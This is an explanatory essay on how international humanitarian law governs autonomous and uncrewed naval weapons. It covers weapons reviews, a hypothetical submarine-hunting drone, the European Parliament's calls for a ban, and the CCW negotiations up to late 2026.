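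It is also uncertain which of these rules would apply to an armed uncrewed craft. Nasu and Letts think that a single-use craft would probably count as a torpedo, while one that the navy recovers and reuses would not. They add that a recoverable craft may be just as dangerous to innocent ships, so a court could extend the torpedo rule to it, given the rule's purpose. The court would then have to decide when a craft that can turn around and search again has "missed". *From technology to law* finds mines the more useful comparison for sea drones, partly because the law does not clearly distinguish mines from torpedoes.

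In his 2024 post, Heintschel von Heinegg draws another distinction, which he credits to the Newport Manual. Mines that deny the enemy access to an area are a method of warfare, whereas mines designed or used to attack a specific target are a means of warfare. An autonomous vehicle on patrol could fit both categories, because it keeps submarines out of an area by threatening to attack them. He does not explain how the distinction would apply to such a vehicle.

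### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of the Protocol requires each state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers consider treaties on specific weapons as well as the general prohibitions described above. According to Dinstein and Dahl, they must decide whether the weapon's design and intended use allow people to apply the targeting rules properly, but they do not have to predict whether it will comply on every occasion.

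The United States is not a party to the Protocol. Under the Oslo Manual, a non-party state "should" review a weapon when acquiring it. American forces carry out reviews under their own instructions. Marco Roscini's chapter in the same volume as Heintschel von Heinegg's paper quotes a 2011 US Air Force instruction. Under that instruction, reviewers check first whether the weapon is specifically banned, then whether it causes superfluous injury, and then whether it can be directed at a specific military objective.

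Germany has been a party to Additional Protocol I since 1991, so it has to review any new weapon its navy adopts, including one that another country has already approved. Suppose the German navy bought an armed underwater vehicle from an American company. German reviewers could use the American test data but would have to reach their own conclusion, because Germany has treaty obligations that the United States does not, such as the Protocol's environmental prohibition. Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how strict any country's procedure is.

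The duty to review applies to a craft only if it counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare. Heintschel von Heinegg classifies any UMS used for attack as a means of warfare. Under this classification, a party to the Protocol has to review such a craft even if the navy also registers it as a warship.

His Sanremo paper does not mention reviews, although the same conference held two panels on them. He concludes that UMS are lawful as a category, but that conclusion cannot replace a review of a particular system. Two vehicles with the same hull and torpedo may run very different software, and one may be much worse at telling a submarine from a fishing trawler.

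A system that learns from data is especially hard to review. Engineers can test a magnetic fuse by exposing it to known fields, and they can explain why it fires. A trained classifier may perform well on thousands of recordings and still fail on one made in colder or saltier water, and its designers may not be able to predict which recordings it will get wrong. Navies also have few recordings of the enemy submarines that matter most, and the enemy will try to deceive the sensors. If the software keeps learning after deployment, the weapon at sea will differ somewhat from the one the reviewers tested. A sensible review would therefore limit where and how the navy may use the system and require a new review after any significant software change.

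### Do the rules presuppose human judgement?

Critics object that targeting law was written for people. Article 57 places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and words such as "feasible" and "excessive" call for judgement about a particular situation. It is not obvious that a machine makes such a judgement by producing a number. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) has a chapter on how far the law permits reliance on autonomous functions in targeting decisions.

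Heintschel von Heinegg does not answer this objection in the Sanremo paper. He writes "system and/or operator", which assumes that a machine may verify a target or estimate collateral damage. The Oslo Manual, which he helped draft, contains a better reply. Dinstein and Dahl stress there that the law imposes obligations on people, not weapons. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon must judge whether it can comply with the law in the conditions it will meet, given its abilities and limits. Human judgement is still necessary, but much of it comes before launch.

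This reply works well if conditions are predictable. It weakens as the mission gets longer or the area larger, because the commander is then judging situations nobody has yet seen. The Oslo experts' argument is plausible because of constraints on where, and against what, militaries use such weapons, and the ICRC warns that militaries are loosening those constraints.

Responsibility is also less clear than the reply suggests. Under the Oslo Manual, everyone involved is responsible for their own part, including the mission commander, the software's programmers and the legal advisers. But the manual's experts concede that it is unclear exactly where criminal responsibility for a particular act by an autonomous weapon would lie. They also think that if two sides are fighting for control of a hacked weapon and it crashes and harms civilians, it may be impossible to hold either side responsible.

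### An example: hunting submarines in a fixed area

In a hypothetical case, two states are at war, and a frigate captain launches a recoverable underwater vehicle armed with two torpedoes. The vehicle is to patrol a square of deep ocean, 30 nautical miles on each side, for ten days and attack any submarine it detects. No shipping lane crosses the square. The vehicle will be out of contact while submerged.

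The vehicle probably passes the test of weapons law, since it can direct a torpedo at a particular submarine. If its state is a party to the Protocol, reviewers should already have checked how often it mistakes other things for submarines. The torpedoes must become harmless if they miss.

The order is too broad. Almost every large submarine is a warship, but not necessarily an enemy one. Submarines belonging to neutral states or the captain's allies may lawfully cross the high seas. The captain should restrict the vehicle to the signatures of known enemy submarines and have it hold fire whenever the match is uncertain. Proportionality is unlikely to be a problem in this area, because civilians are rarely near a submerged submarine in deep water far from shipping.

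The ten days are harder to justify. The two states might agree to a ceasefire on the sixth day, and the vehicle would keep hunting. The captain could have it come up every few hours to check for messages, and have it stop attacking if it misses a check. Coming up would make the vehicle easier for the enemy to find, but the checks are probably a feasible precaution. The captain could also order it to attack only submerged submarines, so that it would not fire at a damaged one that had surfaced to surrender.

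With these changes, the mission would probably be lawful under both Heintschel von Heinegg's five requirements and the Oslo Manual. If the captain moved the same vehicle to a busy strait used by ferries and neutral submarines, the weapon would still be lawful, but using it there might not be, because a mistaken identification would be more likely and could kill many more people. The captain could require the vehicle to surface and get approval before each shot, but the target submarine might well be gone before an answer arrived.

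## Does he think autonomous weapons should be banned?

Heintschel von Heinegg probably does not think autonomous weapons should be banned as a whole class, although this is partly an inference. Judging by their titles, his most direct discussions of the question are a 2015 essay and a 2023 book chapter, but not even their abstracts are freely available.

Heintschel von Heinegg's view that autonomous maritime systems are not unlawful in themselves concerns only existing law, and states may have good reasons to ban a weapon that is lawful today. They did so in 1995, when they banned blinding lasers in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states can add rules on particular weapons. A lawyer could have thought the lasers lawful in 1994 and still supported the protocol a year later.

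### The 2015 essay and the 2023 chapter

The essay is listed in Heintschel von Heinegg's list of publications (*Schriftenverzeichnis*) as "The Exasperating Debate on the Legality of Unmanned Systems – Time for a Realistic Approach". It runs to 18 pages in a volume for the seventieth birthday of Torsten Stein, another German international lawyer. He evidently found the debate tiresome, but the title doesn't show whose arguments tired him or what he considered realistic. "Unmanned systems" also include remotely piloted drones, and someone who defends their legality may still object to weapons that select their own targets.

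The 2023 chapter is more relevant because it discusses lethal autonomous weapons and IHL "in Light of the EU Parliament Resolution to Ban Such Systems". It was published in Marquardt and Blockmans's *The European Union's Contribution to International Peace and Security* (2023), a volume in honour of the EU lawyer Gert-Jan van Hegelsom. The subject suited van Hegelsom, who appears in the United Nations' *List of participants* (2019) as head of the legal affairs division of the EU's diplomatic service and a member of the EU delegation to that year's CCW talks on autonomous weapons.

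Heintschel von Heinegg was already interested in weapons bans in 1998, when he published an article on the Red Cross's initiatives to ban conventional weapons.

### What the European Parliament asked for

The European Parliament has called for a ban more than once. It did so in 2014, as the Dutch peace organisation PAX notes in *European parliament for killer robot ban*. But the chapter most likely concerns the resolution of 12 September 2018, which dealt specifically with autonomous weapons. Six political groups tabled it together, and Parliament adopted it by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions.

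The resolution's first main request was for a common European position "that ensures meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapon systems", which Conn (2018) quotes in *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*. The critical functions are selecting a target and attacking it. The second was for international negotiations on a "legally binding instrument prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons systems", a demand that campaigners took up in Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call*. Neither request was binding, because the member states decide their own positions on disarmament.

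The European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* gives some of the reasons in its summary of the debate. Bad code or a cyberattack could make such a weapon malfunction. Members also knew of an August 2017 open letter in which 116 founders of robotics and AI companies urged governments to prevent an arms race.

The scope of the proposed ban is less clear. The Parliament defined lethal autonomous weapons as those without meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets, but its examples ranged from missiles capable of selective targeting to machines that learn. Navies have had such missiles for decades. If an officer who fires one at a known enemy ship has meaningful control over it, the missile does not meet the definition, even though the Parliament listed missiles of this kind as an example.

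In December 2020 the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee used the term differently, saying that lethal autonomous weapons should be a last resort and lawful "only if subject to human control", as quoted in Janes' *No human out of the loop for autonomous weapons*. Under the 2018 definition, a weapon subject to meaningful human control would not be a lethal autonomous weapon. A lawyer could criticise this inconsistency whether or not he agreed with the Parliament's aims.

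### The *Dehumanization of Warfare* project

On 13 and 14 February 2015, Heintschel von Heinegg held a conference at the Viadrina on the "dehumanization" of warfare. The organisers used the word to mean the loss of human control over weapons, and applied it to cyber operations as well as to uncrewed and autonomous systems. They wanted to know whether existing international law could regulate both effectively, and whether its basic principles needed reinterpreting.

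In their German-language report *Dehumanisierung der Kriegführung*, Singer and Neugebauer (2015) report the conclusion that no new rules were necessary "at the present time". The same law governs autonomous weapons and all other weapons, and whether a particular system is lawful depends on what the technology can do. They add that ethical objections have no legal force of their own, although states could decide to ban certain systems for ethical reasons.

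Despite this conclusion, the speakers disagreed a good deal. Some doubted that any machine would ever be able to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Others pointed out that the German constitution forbids the state to treat a person as a mere object. They argued that the state does this when it lets an algorithm's probability estimate decide whether someone lives. If they are right, Germany could face limits on autonomous weapons that do not come from IHL.

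Some supporters of a ban argued that a machine cannot refuse an order as a human can, and that this ability is essential to preserving a minimum of humanity in war. Their opponents replied that the law already incorporates so much of ethics that a machine only needs to obey it. But the rule of proportionality leaves commanders a lot of discretion, so an order may be lawful and still be one that a decent soldier would hesitate to carry out.

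The speakers were also divided on weapons reviews. Singer and Neugebauer call it a "question of faith" whether reviews can keep immature technology off the battlefield, since many states have ignored restrictive rules before. Participants in the land and sea systems panel were more optimistic. They pointed out that a machine has no instinct for self-preservation and can take greater risks to check a target before firing. They expected hardly any difficulty with distinction or proportionality at sea, because targets there are usually isolated. Heintschel von Heinegg wrote the same the following year.

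Despite the overall conclusion, there were two proposals for a narrow ban. One would have covered systems that can teach themselves something nobody foresaw, and the other would have covered systems too unpredictable for anyone to guarantee that they will operate lawfully. The second proposal came from people who rejected "meaningful human control", the campaigners' main concept, as a legal standard.

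Singer and Neugebauer expected the conference volume in the first half of 2016, but *Dehumanization of Warfare*, edited by Heintschel von Heinegg, Robert Frau and Tassilo Singer, came out in 2018. Most speakers had agreed to write 15 to 20 pages each, while Heintschel von Heinegg's chapter on uncrewed vessels is eight pages long.

The conference is only indirect evidence of what he thinks. He organised it, but Singer and Neugebauer wrote the report, and they do not attribute the arguments to individual speakers. The conclusion was also explicitly provisional, since they thought lawyers would have to wait for the technology to develop and then look at the question again.

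### The case for a treaty

Human Rights Watch has been one of the main supporters of a ban. Mary Wareham worked there and coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Her *Report on Activities* (2016) sets out the campaign's demand that states ban these weapons to keep meaningful human control over the selection of targets and "over every individual attack". Some supporters maintain that IHL already presupposes such control. On that view, a treaty would make explicit what the law implies, and governments could no longer argue about it.

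Supporters of a ban also want to act early. At the CCW meeting in April 2016, Costa Rica argued that states should prohibit the weapons before anyone builds them, as they had done with blinding lasers. Zambia wanted states to consider a ban because it did not think weapons reviews were sufficient. Each state conducts its own reviews, so a government that wants a weapon also appoints the people who review it.

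In May 2021 the ICRC made a narrower proposal, recommending new binding rules that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed requiring effective human supervision and setting limits on, for example, the types of target, the duration and area of use, and the presence of civilians. The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons closely resembles the second proposal at the Viadrina conference.

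Taken literally, the campaign's demand would ban the submarine-hunting vehicle in the earlier example, because nobody controls the individual attack. But the ICRC's proposal might allow it, although the vehicle would be difficult to supervise effectively while submerged.

### The case that existing law suffices

Opponents of a ban point first to the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, which apply to every weapon. Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* calls these rules a robust baseline and argues that the states developing the technology are more likely to respect them than norms from UN human rights bodies. It also objects that a ban, or even a moratorium, would need a workable line between autonomous and highly automated weapons. The Parliament's shifting use of the term suggests that this line is hard to draw.

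The law journal article *Autonomous Weapons* reports the argument that greater autonomy could make attacks more accurate and so reduce the danger to civilians. The United States and Israel mentioned such benefits in 2016. Private companies are also developing much of the technology for civilian purposes, which would make a ban hard to verify or enforce. An inspector looking at an uncrewed boat from the pier could not tell whether its software waits for an operator's approval before firing.

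These points are stronger objections to some treaties than to others. The claim about accuracy is a reason to allow weapons that really are more accurate, and a treaty could permit only those. Compliance is hard to verify for any rule about software, including the existing ones, and states banned blinding lasers without setting up inspections.

By early 2023, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, a broad range of countries favoured prohibiting autonomous weapons that do not allow sufficient human control and regulating the rest. They included many of the countries developing the technology. Governments that support this position can still disagree about which weapons to prohibit, because they may interpret "sufficient" differently.

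### Where Heintschel von Heinegg fits

On the available evidence, he is closer to those who think existing law is enough. He applies ordinary targeting law to autonomous maritime weapons, and his fellow experts on the Oslo Manual found no general requirement for human supervision. He also seems to prefer adapting old rules over writing new treaties. For example, he has proposed a joint statement on uncrewed vessels.

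But nearly all of this concerns the sea, and the isolation of most naval targets doesn't justify a weapon that hunts individual fighters in a town. He could consistently support a ban on such weapons. He could also think that existing law is adequate and still not want his own country to deploy every weapon it permits. The Netherlands took roughly this position in 2016, when it told the CCW meeting that existing IHL was sufficient but that it did not support deploying weapons without meaningful human control.

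The 2023 chapter may well qualify this account of his views, since he wrote it eight years after the conference and had a specific proposal for a ban to consider.

### His part in the Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014. They first held three informal meetings of experts, and since 2017 they have met as a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all parties to the treaty. Ninety-four countries attended the third informal meeting, in April 2016. Participants generally agreed that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist yet, and by the end of the week 14 states supported a ban.

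Heintschel von Heinegg does not appear to have spoken at any of these meetings. The published speaker lists for 2014, 2015 and 2016 do not name him, and he was not among the five members of the August 2018 expert panel listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. He is also not listed in any state's delegation for 2019, including Germany's, which consisted mainly of diplomats and defence ministry officials. These records do not cover every session or side event, so he may have attended without speaking.

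People he had worked with did take part in the talks. William Boothby, with whom he wrote two books, spoke about IHL at the 2015 meeting, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts*. Cecilie Hellestveit, who had co-edited a conference volume with him, was among the 34 experts invited in 2016. Singer and Neugebauer also mention that some speakers from the Viadrina conference were involved in the talks, and they thought its findings would probably reach the diplomats. The findings may have reached them, but it would be hard to trace any government's position back to the conference.

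### The talks in late 2026

Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* explains that the experts had a mandate for 2026 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. They met for five days in March and five more in late summer. University of Halle's *Geneva* (2026), by researchers who followed the March session, describes negotiations over a "rolling text", or working draft. The mandate was due to expire at the end of the year, so the Seventh Review Conference in November was to decide what to do next.

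The conference did not open treaty negotiations because the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and then rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). On 21 November, states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

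The work will continue until 2028, and the experts are to recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one because the task is now to produce an instrument, not just its elements. A binding protocol remains possible, but a later CCW meeting would have to adopt it, again by consensus. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the result an "empty agreement".

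Supporters of a ban could leave the CCW and write a treaty elsewhere. Wareham points to two precedents. After the CCW produced only a weak protocol on landmines in 1996, Canada started the process that led to the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. After CCW talks on cluster munitions failed in 2006, Norway started a similar process that led to a convention two years later. States that want a ban could move much faster this way, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, their navies could keep using them under the existing law of targeting.
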